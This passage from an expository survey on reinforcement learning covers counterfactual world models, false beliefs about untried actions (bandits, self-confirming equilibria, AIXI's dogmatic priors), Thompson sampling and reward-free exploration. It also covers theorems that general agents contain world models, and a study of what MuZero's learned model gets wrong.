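An agent that avoids all these errors and knows the exact distribution of outcomes after every action may still be unable to answer a hindsight query about a particular episode. In the earlier example, the first action's outcome is U, and the second's is U in one world and 1 − U in the other. Without seeing the first outcome, we can guess 0.5 for the second and get an average squared error of 1/12 in both worlds. No rule that uses the first outcome does better in both.

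*Counterfactual World Models* extends this to generative models. Such a model can produce outcomes by feeding random noise through a function that depends on the action. After an event, we might recover the noise that would have produced it and feed the same noise through the function for another action to infer what would have happened. But we can relabel the noise separately for each action, which changes this answer without changing any predicted distribution. For instance, if the noise U is uniform on [0, 1], we can replace U with 1 − U for only one action. So even if a model fits the distributions perfectly, its training data doesn't test its answer about what would have happened.

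Further assumptions can settle the question. If the disturbance simply adds to the effect of the action, we can keep the observed surprise and change only the predicted effect:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

In the steering example, the next distance from the lane's centre is 0.9z + 0.8a plus a disturbance. At z = 1 and a = −0.5, the prediction is 0.5. If the car ends up at 0.8, a gust of wind may have added 0.3. With the same gust and no steering (a = 0), the car would have ended up at 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2.

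But suppose the disturbance was a slack steering linkage that delivered only a quarter of the correction. Without steering, the slack would have had no effect, and the car would have been at 0.9. Data can sometimes show signs of this kind of disturbance, since the outcomes would vary less when nobody steers. But data can't rule it out, because in the example with U and 1 − U the outcomes vary equally under both actions.

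*Counterfactual World Models* proves that the additive rule is a good approximation over short times when the action and the disturbance act as separate smooth forces, such as a boat's engine and a current. In four simulated environments, the rule raised the share of variance explained by the predictions from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent without retraining. It can fail when objects collide or when a fault scales the command.

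Some uses of individual counterfactuals don't require knowing the true causal model. Kim and colleagues use counterfactuals during training to separate the effect of an action from luck. They note that several causal models can fit the same decision process, and that using any of them still gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the policy.

For an investigator reconstructing a particular near miss, the choice matters. In their study of driving simulators, Zhang and colleagues write H for the footage before the drivers' paths diverge, a′ for the alternative trajectory, F⁺ for the footage of what actually followed, and w for everything about the world, including what the camera hasn't yet shown. A simulator's direct prediction is

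p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

while the individual counterfactual is

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw

As in the two-box game, both formulas average the same responses over different beliefs about what is hidden. If the earlier footage suggests a 10 per cent chance that a car is about to pull out of a side street, the direct prediction should show the car doing so in a tenth of its futures. If the later footage shows the car pulling out, the counterfactual should include that every time, provided the new trajectory wouldn't have affected the car.

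Zhang and colleagues tested two driving models on 186 cases in a simulator that could replay the same world with a different trajectory. They scored each prediction from 0 if the event was missing to 1 if it matched the replay. Direct predictions averaged 0.38 for one model and 0.31 for the other. When the researchers projected the later footage into the new camera position and let the same models fill in the rest, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Each prediction covered one second, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Over a longer period, the driver of the emerging car might have braked in response to the new trajectory, which the recorded footage alone couldn't show.

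## Why can false beliefs about avoided actions last?

An agent's choices determine which actions it gets evidence about. If it believes that an action is bad, it avoids the action, and its traces then contain nothing that could correct the belief. We saw earlier that no amount of data identifies the response to an unsupported action, and here the belief keeps the action unsupported.

### A route the driver never tries

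Suppose our driver can go home by the main road or a back road and cares only about arriving in time for dinner. She knows from long experience that the main road gets her home in time on half of all evenings. The back road would do so on 90 per cent of them, but she has never taken it and puts the chance at 1/3.

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff. A greedy driver therefore takes the main road every evening, because she estimates its payoff at 0.5 and the back road's at 1/3. She expects to be on time half the time, and she is, so her forecasts are accurate. But the back road would get her to four more dinners in every ten evenings.

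The opposite mistake would correct itself. If the back road worked on only 1/3 of evenings and she believed it worked on 90 per cent, she would take it and soon find out she was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, draw this contrast for economic policy, using "superstition" to mean an objectively false belief. A government that wrongly believes a bad policy is good will try it and learn from the results, but if it wrongly believes a good policy is bad, it will never try the policy and so will get no new data to correct the belief.

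The simulated agent can either stay with a safe option, worth the same as a 50 per cent success rate, or use a new one. A reward one step later counts δ times as much, so a higher discount factor δ means a more patient agent. The last two columns give the share of discounted time the agent spends on the better option.

| New option's true success rate | Rate the agent expects | Share at δ = 0.5 | Share at δ = 0.9 |
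|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.102 | 0.392 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.061 | 0.475 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.506 |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Patience helps in the third row because a good result would bring benefits for a long time, so an option can be worth trying even when it will probably disappoint. Suppose the driver's belief about the back road is a Beta distribution with parameters α = 1 and β = 2, which has mean α/(α + β) = 1/3. Each evening on that road adds 1 to α if she is on time and 1 to β if she is late. Under Fudenberg and Levine's rules, an agent with δ = 0.5 should abandon the new option once α − β is −1 or lower, and an agent with δ = 0.9 once it is −2 or lower.

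The driver starts at −1. With δ = 0.5 she never tries the back road. With δ = 0.9 she tries it, and each evening the difference rises with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. The chance that it ever reaches −2 is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. So in eight cases out of nine she switches to the back road for good. In the ninth she gives it up, usually after being late on the first evening, and her belief is then further from the truth than before.

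### How a greedy agent gets stuck

A false belief can form without a pessimistic prior. Suppose a new driver has no opinion about either road, tries each once, and from then on takes the one with the better average. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, she is late by the back road and on time by the main road. The back road's average is then 0 and the main road's average can never fall to 0, so she never takes the back road again.

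*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when this can happen. A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. The central concept is a decoy, a false account of the payoffs that is correct about one option but wrongly makes that option the best. For the driver, "main road 0.5, back road 1/3" is a decoy because it gives the correct figure for the main road but wrongly makes the main road the better choice.

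For problems with finitely many possible accounts, they prove that a greedy agent succeeds if and only if there is no decoy. Success means that the agent's average loss per step, compared with always choosing the best option, goes to zero. If the driver knew that the two success rates add up to 1.4, she could infer from the main road's 0.5 that the back road's rate is 0.9, and no decoy would be possible. If there is a decoy, a greedy agent that starts with one sample of each option has some chance, possibly tiny, of choosing the wrong option forever.

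Decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy agents fail in almost all problems where the payoff is a linear or smooth function of the option. Greedy agents can do well when payoffs depend linearly on circumstances that change from step to step and are diverse enough, because the changes lead the agent to take different actions without deliberate exploration.

### What Bayesian learning guarantees

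A Bayesian agent weighs every hypothesis it considers possible. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that two observers who watch the same data will eventually agree about the future, provided that the first does not rule out anything the second considers possible. If the first observer is the agent and the second uses the true probabilities, the theorem implies that the agent's predictions will eventually become accurate under the same condition.

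QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem in terms of the true process, Q, and the agent's prediction of it, P. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event in the entire future. If absolute continuity holds, dₙ goes to zero with probability 1 under Q.

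The proof follows the ratio Zₙ of the probability that Q gave to the data so far to the probability that P gave. Under P, the expected next value of this ratio is always its current value, and the ratio settles down to a limit Z∞. The distance is

dₙ = E_P[ |Z∞ − Zₙ| given the first n observations ] / (2Zₙ)

As the ratio settles, the numerator goes to zero, while the denominator stays away from zero on data that Q generates. The condition holds if the agent gives the true process some positive weight w from the start, since Zₙ then cannot exceed 1/w.

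Observers can take a long time to agree about the whole future. In the lecture's simulation of a biased coin, one observer begins by expecting heads 11 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but dₙ is still 0.23.

For an agent, P and Q are both joint processes under the agent's own policy, so the theorem covers only the histories that policy produces. The greedy driver satisfies it trivially, because her true future and her predicted future are both an endless series of evenings on the main road, with a fair coin toss deciding dinner each time. So dₙ is zero from the first evening, even though her belief about the back road stays wrong by 0.57.

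### A prior that punishes every deviation

Even a very broad prior does not guarantee that an agent will correct such beliefs. AIXI, the idealised planning agent mentioned earlier, gives positive weight to every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Its predictions of the value of its own policy converge to the truth. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that its prior can make it follow almost any policy, however poor.

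The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. The value V of a policy is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, any prior mixture ξ over all computable environments, and any ε > 0, there is a new mixture ξ′ that also gives positive weight to every computable environment. Under ξ′, π's action is the only optimal one after every history that π could have produced and after which ξ gives π a value above ε.

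The construction is short. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays zero for ever after any deviation. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, every observation has the same probability under ν as under ξ, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). A deviation has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε, so the agent never deviates.

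With ε = 0.1, the agent gives about 91 per cent of the weight to the punishing environment and values any deviation at 0.091 or less. It will stay with a policy worth 0.11 even if another would yield nearly 1. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that is rewarded for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. What they call a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a policy that gets every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half.

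This prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the programming language behind it unnatural, though they also point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The prior is not extreme by the usual standard, because every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its original weight, or one twentieth when ε = 0.1. A factor of twenty adds at most a few errors in total for an agent that only predicts, but it can determine what an agent that acts ever gets to see.

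One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, which succeeds at predicting the sequence because it ignores the threat of later punishment. Bayesian agents also approach optimal behaviour in environments where no mistake is permanent, if they look further ahead as time goes on. The problem is general outside such cases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ itself.

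### Wrong beliefs that hold a game in place

Economists found the same structure in games, where the untested beliefs are about what other people would do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play. A Nash equilibrium requires the beliefs to be correct everywhere, including at points the players never reach.

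Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which a policy maker chooses high or low inflation and a representative consumer responds. The policy maker gets a payoff of 2 for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. Unemployment will be low under either policy, but the policy maker believes that low inflation causes high unemployment.

| Policy | True payoff | Payoff the policy maker expects |
|---|---|---|
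| High inflation | 2 | 2 |
| Low inflation | 3 | 1 |

The policy maker chooses high inflation, expects a payoff of 2 and gets it. (The paper puts the realised payoff at 1, but the payoffs it lists add up to 2.) The same outcome can occur in a Nash equilibrium, but only if the consumer would respond to low inflation with high unemployment, and the consumer has no reason to. A policy maker who knew the consumer's preferences could work this out without trying low inflation.

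A little evidence about avoided actions can make false beliefs about them worse. In another example, two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor, and occasionally one refuses. The investor then invests only in the other country, so refusing looks disastrous. If both refused, the investor would still invest, and each country's total welfare would be 4 instead of 3. Accurate data on single refusals can therefore lead the countries to believe, wrongly, that refusing together would also be disastrous.

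Such errors seem to be costly in laboratory games. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Fudenberg and Levine compare the losses players could have recognised from their own experience with those they could have discovered only by acting differently. The proposers' undiscovered losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly accepted by rejecting offers. Subjects typically play only about ten rounds, so they have little reason to experiment.

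Kalai and Lehrer reached a similar idea through Bayesian learning. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that players whose beliefs are compatible with the true strategies come to predict the future play of a repeated game accurately. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) traces this result to Blackwell and Dubins. Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* studies subjective equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs predict the actual probabilities of play, so further updating can only reinforce those beliefs. *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applies the idea to a single player facing a bandit problem, which is the driver's situation.

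The range of false beliefs that can last depends on what players observe. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) studies players who suspect that all their models are wrong. He proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of actions that can persist in equilibrium. There is no equally general rule for what happens when players become more averse to uncertainty.

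### Random trials and Thompson sampling

The simplest remedy is to try rejected actions at random. Suppose the greedy driver takes the back road on a random 1 per cent of evenings and updates her Beta belief each time. She prefers the back road once α exceeds β, which takes 2.5 trials on average, or about 250 evenings. By then she has missed about 100 dinners she would have made by the back road. If she keeps the rule after switching, she takes the worse road on 1 per cent of evenings for ever. With more frequent trials, she would find the error sooner but take the worse road more often after switching.

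The burden of experimenting may also fall on other people. Slivkins and colleagues note that when an online service experiments, today's users bear the risk and later users get most of the benefit. A platform also can't force its customers to try unfamiliar products.

Random trials work badly when a reward requires a long series of correct actions. If an agent has to choose correctly between two actions twenty times in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts.

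An agent using Thompson sampling explores in proportion to its doubt. It draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. The driver would draw a success rate for the back road from her Beta distribution and take that road if the rate is above 0.5.

| Experience of the back road | Average estimate | Chance that she takes it next |
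|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| on time once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| on time three times | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| late once | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| late three times | 0.17 | 0.03 |

She tries the back road within four evenings on average, although her estimate is as pessimistic as before. If it really were the worse road, she would try it less often as the evidence built up. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an upper limit on the expected total loss for an agent that starts with uniform beliefs. With K options and T steps, the limit grows like √(KT ln T), so the average loss per step goes to zero.

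Thompson sampling also weakens dogmatic priors, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as a remedy for AIXI. With ε = 0.1, the agent samples an environment other than the punishing one about one time in eleven. If the best policy for the sampled environment departs from π, the agent departs from π too, and any positive reward afterwards permanently rules out the punishing environment. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected value of a Thompson-sampling agent's policy converges to the best possible value, for any countable class of environments that contains the true one.

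### Exploring for any later goal

Thompson sampling stops trying an action once the action is clearly bad for the agent's present goal. If the goal changes, the agent may not have learned what it now needs. Reward-free exploration avoids this by collecting data before anyone specifies a reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that will have to perform dozens of tasks, and a regulator who wants to check a system against several safety criteria after the data have been collected.

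*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the modern form of the problem. The agent first explores for some number of episodes without seeing any reward. Someone then names a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and the agent has to find a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has collected. In the paper's method, the agent learns to reach each state in turn, which yields a set of policies that together cover every state it has a non-negligible chance of reaching. The agent then runs these policies, takes random actions in the target states, and estimates how each action changes the state.

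The necessary number of episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

S²AH³/ε²

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no method can do better in general, and an algorithm from 2021 already achieved this figure. Each factor has a meaning:

- S is the number of states. It appears once because the agent has to learn about every state, and again because each action can lead to any of S next states and a later reward may depend on any of them.
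- A is the number of actions, all of which the agent has to try.
- H is the number of steps in an episode. One factor of H arises because the environment may respond differently at each step. The other two reflect the larger total reward in a long episode, which makes a fixed error harder to achieve.
- ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward. Halving it takes four times as many episodes, as usual when estimating averages.

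With ten states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 5 million episodes. If the agent knows the reward in advance, the figure is SAH³/ε², or 500,000. Jin and colleagues attribute the extra factor of S to the need for good coverage. Ridel and Cohen show that an agent can avoid this factor, for small enough ε, if the reward will come from a known and fairly small set of candidates. The factor can also disappear when the environment has more structure. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, study environments whose dynamics are linear in d known features. Their bound contains d² whether or not the agent knows the reward.

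Even this method leaves parts of the model unreliable. Jin and colleagues ignore states that no policy can reach with more than a small probability, because these states hardly affect any policy's value. The resulting model is good enough to plan for any reward, which is a slightly weaker requirement than being right about every sequence of actions.

### When a trial cannot be undone

Reward-free exploration assumes that the agent can start again after every episode, but a driver who tests what happens without braking at a cliff edge may be killed.

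An agent might have to press one of two identical switches, where one ends all reward forever and the other secures the maximum. No method can guarantee a low loss in this case, because the agent can learn which switch is which only by pressing one. The 2016 proof that Thompson sampling's average loss goes to zero therefore also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

Requiring an agent to eventually act optimally in every environment can itself be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent must explore so much that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually either is destroyed or becomes too limited to destroy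 itself. Leike and Hutter raise a similar concern about BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration. Its average performance approaches the optimum whatever its prior, but only because it takes actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet this standard of optimality by falling into a trap, since the best policy inside a trap may be easy to find.

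There is therefore a case for leaving some beliefs untested. Let p be the probability that a trial causes irreversible harm, L the size of the harm, and G the gain if all goes well. The trial is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)G > pL

The driver should try the back road, because L is only one late dinner. At the cliff edge, the harm may be 10,000 times as large as the few seconds she might gain, so the risk would be worth taking only if p were below about 1 in 10,000. She can't estimate p from her own traces, because they look the same whether her caution is a superstition or has kept her alive.

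An agent can also learn about actions it avoids by asking someone who already knows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proposes an agent that asks a mentor unless its state is similar to one it has asked about before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a run is the product of the chances at each step, so a good average isn't enough. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. The paper therefore aims to make the total added risk go to zero, and proves that its agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. But if the mentor wrongly believes that a harmless action is dangerous, the agent may never learn that it is harmless.

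## Does acting well require a model of every action?

An agent can do one job well while knowing little about the actions it avoids. The driver who never tries the back road is wrong about it, but she does as well as anyone could on the main road. People have long disputed whether an agent with many jobs can do the same. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the view that it can't to a 1970 theorem in which Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. On the other side, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that robots can do without internal models because the world is its own best model.

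### A theorem about agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to every action. The environment has finitely many states and actions (at least two actions), and the agent always sees the current state. The probability P_ss′(a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a depends on nothing else and doesn't change over time. These transition probabilities make up the whole environment channel. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out the cliff edge.

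The simplest goal is to bring about one of a given set of states and actions now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, called sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

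The agent receives a goal along with the history and picks its actions deterministically. It needn't be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, for every goal of depth up to n. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n above 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

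|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and goals of depth up to n = 201, the error is at most 0.048 if δ = 0.1. It is at most 0.145 even if δ = 0.9, which means the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one. Deeper goals make up for a high failure rate, so we can make the estimate as accurate as we like for any δ below 1. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly like δ/√n + 1/n.

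### Reading a probability from choices

The proof gives a procedure for recovering each probability. Suppose a driver knows the road, and we want to find out from her how often an unbraked car slides at the bend. We give her a goal that she can achieve in two ways, and her first action, on the straight before the bend, commits her to one of them:

- hold speed now, then take the bend ten times without braking and slide at most k times;
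- brake now, then take the bend ten times without braking and slide more than k times.

She can always drive round again, so her chance of success depends only on how many of the ten passes end in a slide. If the true probability is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k slides | More than k slides | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | brake |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | brake |
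| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | brake |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | hold |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | hold |

Her choice switches at k = 3, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.3. The exact match is partly luck, because she would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 passes instead of ten, the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306.

A less competent driver may choose the worse option when the two are close. If δ = 0.5, she can choose either option at k = 2 and k = 3, where the worse one is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. She still has to brake at k = 1 and hold at k = 4. She therefore first switches from braking to holding at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

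The procedure uses only the first action that the policy gives for each value of k, so nobody has to drive round the bend.

The driver's choices may not show whether she has learned about rare events. If an unbraked car slid once in a thousand passes, ten passes would hardly ever include a slide, so she would choose "at most 0" whether she put the chance at 0.001 or at zero. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn very unlikely transitions.

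### Goals that call for avoided actions

The careful driver always brakes because she only wants to get home, but braking would be the wrong action if a film director asked her to slide at the bend. The agent in the theorem is in effect a family of policies, one for each goal. Some goals in the required range call for actions that most goals would rule out, so every action in every state is supported under some goal.

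An agent that has learned only from the careful driver's traces can't achieve all these goals, because it will act the same way whether unbraked cars slide 30 per cent of the time or never. Suppose its goal has k = 0. If it chooses "more than 0 slides", it will certainly fail on the road where unbraked cars never slide, where the other choice would certainly have succeeded. If it chooses "at most 0", it will succeed only 2.8 per cent of the time on the road where they slide 30 per cent of the time, where the other choice would have succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time. So no deterministic agent that has learned only from these traces can meet the bound on both roads with δ below 0.97.

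### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions.

The experiments used a simpler procedure that compares runs of identical outcomes. We could ask the driver, for example, to choose between sliding once and making several clean passes in a row. Three clean passes have probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and a slide has probability 0.3, so she chooses the three passes. Four clean passes have probability 0.240, so she chooses the slide. Only slide probabilities between about 0.28 and 0.32 fit both choices.

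The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of data | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error up to a depth of about 100. Beyond that it hardly changed, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents' own ignorance of the environment. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Their average error still fell roughly as the theorem would suggest, in proportion to one over the square root of the greatest depth they could handle with an average shortfall of at most 4 per cent.

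These results are better evidence for the procedure than for the claim that general agents need models. The researchers built the agents to learn a model and plan with it, so there was certainly a model to find. The random training data also covered every action.

### Short horizons, random choices and hidden states

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues consider a myopic agent, which is optimal for every goal about the next state but needn't be competent at longer goals. They prove that its policy puts no bounds on any single transition probability. If all actions had the same effect, every policy would be optimal for such goals, whatever that effect was. A myopic driver who brakes to avoid sliding shows that braking is at least as safe as holding speed, but the probabilities of sliding could be 0.02 and 0.3, or 0.8 and 0.9. She could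 weigh sliding against not sliding under the same action only if an earlier action let her commit to one of those outcomes.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that randomise their choices, provided δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Below the limit, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the gap between the two is wide enough. In the paper's worked example, the true probability is 0.35, the agent makes 20 attempts and δ is 0.2. The procedure returns 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, depending on how the agent randomises when the options are close.

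He also shows that an agent need not be as general as the original theorem assumes. The goal "at most three slides in ten passes" stands for a list of every order in which the slides could occur, which grows exponentially with the number of passes. A goal that compares one run of slides with one run of clean passes involves only two sequences. For deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, these two-sequence goals give an error that shrinks like (log n)/n, whereas the original bound shrinks like 1/√n when δ is fixed.

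Cifuentes's last extension is to agents that can't see the true state. Such an agent still reveals transition probabilities, even between states it can't tell apart, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After the first action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. It can even achieve a goal without knowing it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if delay were penalized.

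*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the bound on performance for every goal with a bound on average performance over a distribution of tasks. If the agent sees the full state and performs well on average, the transition probabilities are still approximately recoverable. If the agent doesn't see the full state, it needs a memory that works like a belief about the hidden state to perform well.

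### Information in a policy and models in use

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns what someone can work out from an agent's policy, not whether the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions without simulating anything. But the theorem implies that nobody could fill in the table correctly without information about the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent without an explicit model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works.

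Reading the table also requires knowing that the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent only according to its own model, which may be false, the same procedure recovers that model. If we gave the driver paired goals about the back road, we would recover her mistaken belief about its success rate, not the true rate.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) raise a sharper objection in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They call the theorem's goals unnatural and note that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling individual transition probabilities. Cifuentes's random wanderer supports this, since the only skill it needs is judging which count of outcomes is more likely. The theorem is most informative about an agent if we have independent reasons to think it can handle such goals.

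### How little a single task requires

Harwood and colleagues find that an optimal policy for a single reward reveals exactly n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions. They assume that the reward depends on the state and isn't constant, that the policy is deterministic, and that all possible environments are equally likely beforehand.

The proof uses a symmetry between policies. If one policy is optimal in an environment, we can make another optimal by swapping the effects of their actions in each state where they differ. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. If we learn which one is optimal, we learn only the best action in each state.

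For 20 states and five actions, the policy supplies about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment takes 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 probabilities, so the policy supplies about one fortieth of a bit per probability. At the bend, the careful driver's policy supplies only the one bit that braking is better.

### Models that only have to get values right

Even an agent that plans with a model can leave most of the environment out of it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, develop a criterion for what it may omit. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. With a discount factor γ, planning programs often compute values by repeatedly updating a guess v:

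T_π v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_ss′(a) v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. For a given set of policies and set of functions v, a model is value equivalent to the environment if both produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions leaves fewer value-equivalent models. If the sets include every policy and every function, only the perfect model remains.

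Suppose an unbraked car keeps its lane 70 per cent of the time, slides onto the left verge 10 per cent of the time and slides onto the right verge 20 per cent of the time. From those positions, the rest of the journey is worth 10, 4 and 4. Holding speed is then worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.2

A model in which every slide goes left also gives 8.2, so it is just as good for planning this journey. If someone digs a ditch on the left and the value there falls to 0, the model gives 7 instead of the correct 7.8.

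Grimm and colleagues propose proper value equivalence, which requires a model to give the true value function of each policy in a given set. Even when the set contains every policy, many models can meet this requirement, and planning with any of them yields an optimal policy. For instance, a model may represent the background of an image in any way if the background has no effect on rewards.

These models can leave out details of the outcomes, but they still have to cover every action. The set of all policies includes some that hold speed at the bend, so the model must value holding speed correctly. If the set contains only the careful driver's policy, the model can give holding speed any value. The model is then a policy-conditioned prediction of values instead of observations. Grimm and colleagues show that including all deterministic policies guarantees optimal planning, but that leaving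 out even one can break the guarantee. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, and the planner will then choose a worse one.

### What MuZero's model got wrong

MuZero, a program from 2020, applied a similar idea. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a model it had learned. Its training requires the model to predict only the rewards, values and choices of action that follow, not the next board or image. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this training minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

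MuZero chooses an action by simulating many sequences of actions in its model and averaging the results, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The network's policy prior, which learns to imitate the search's earlier choices, suggests which actions to simulate.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such models evaluate policies other than the one that collected the data. The team trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so the researchers could compare each model's predicted rewards for any sequence of actions with the true ones.

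The models predicted the agents' own behaviour almost perfectly over short horizons. The errors grew as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training (ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout). The researchers then tested the models on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. This pattern appeared in all three and seemed to grow stronger with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became more predictable.

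He and colleagues also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, so an agent searching with an early model could overlook a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

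The final experiment tested planning. It replaced the policy prior with one that treats all actions equally, so that the search could explore any action. It also removed MuZero's learned estimates of long-term value, to isolate what the model contributed. In Cart Pole, this search worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the original policy prior restored, planning improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than it would have with the true rules. In Breakout, planning never beat the prior.

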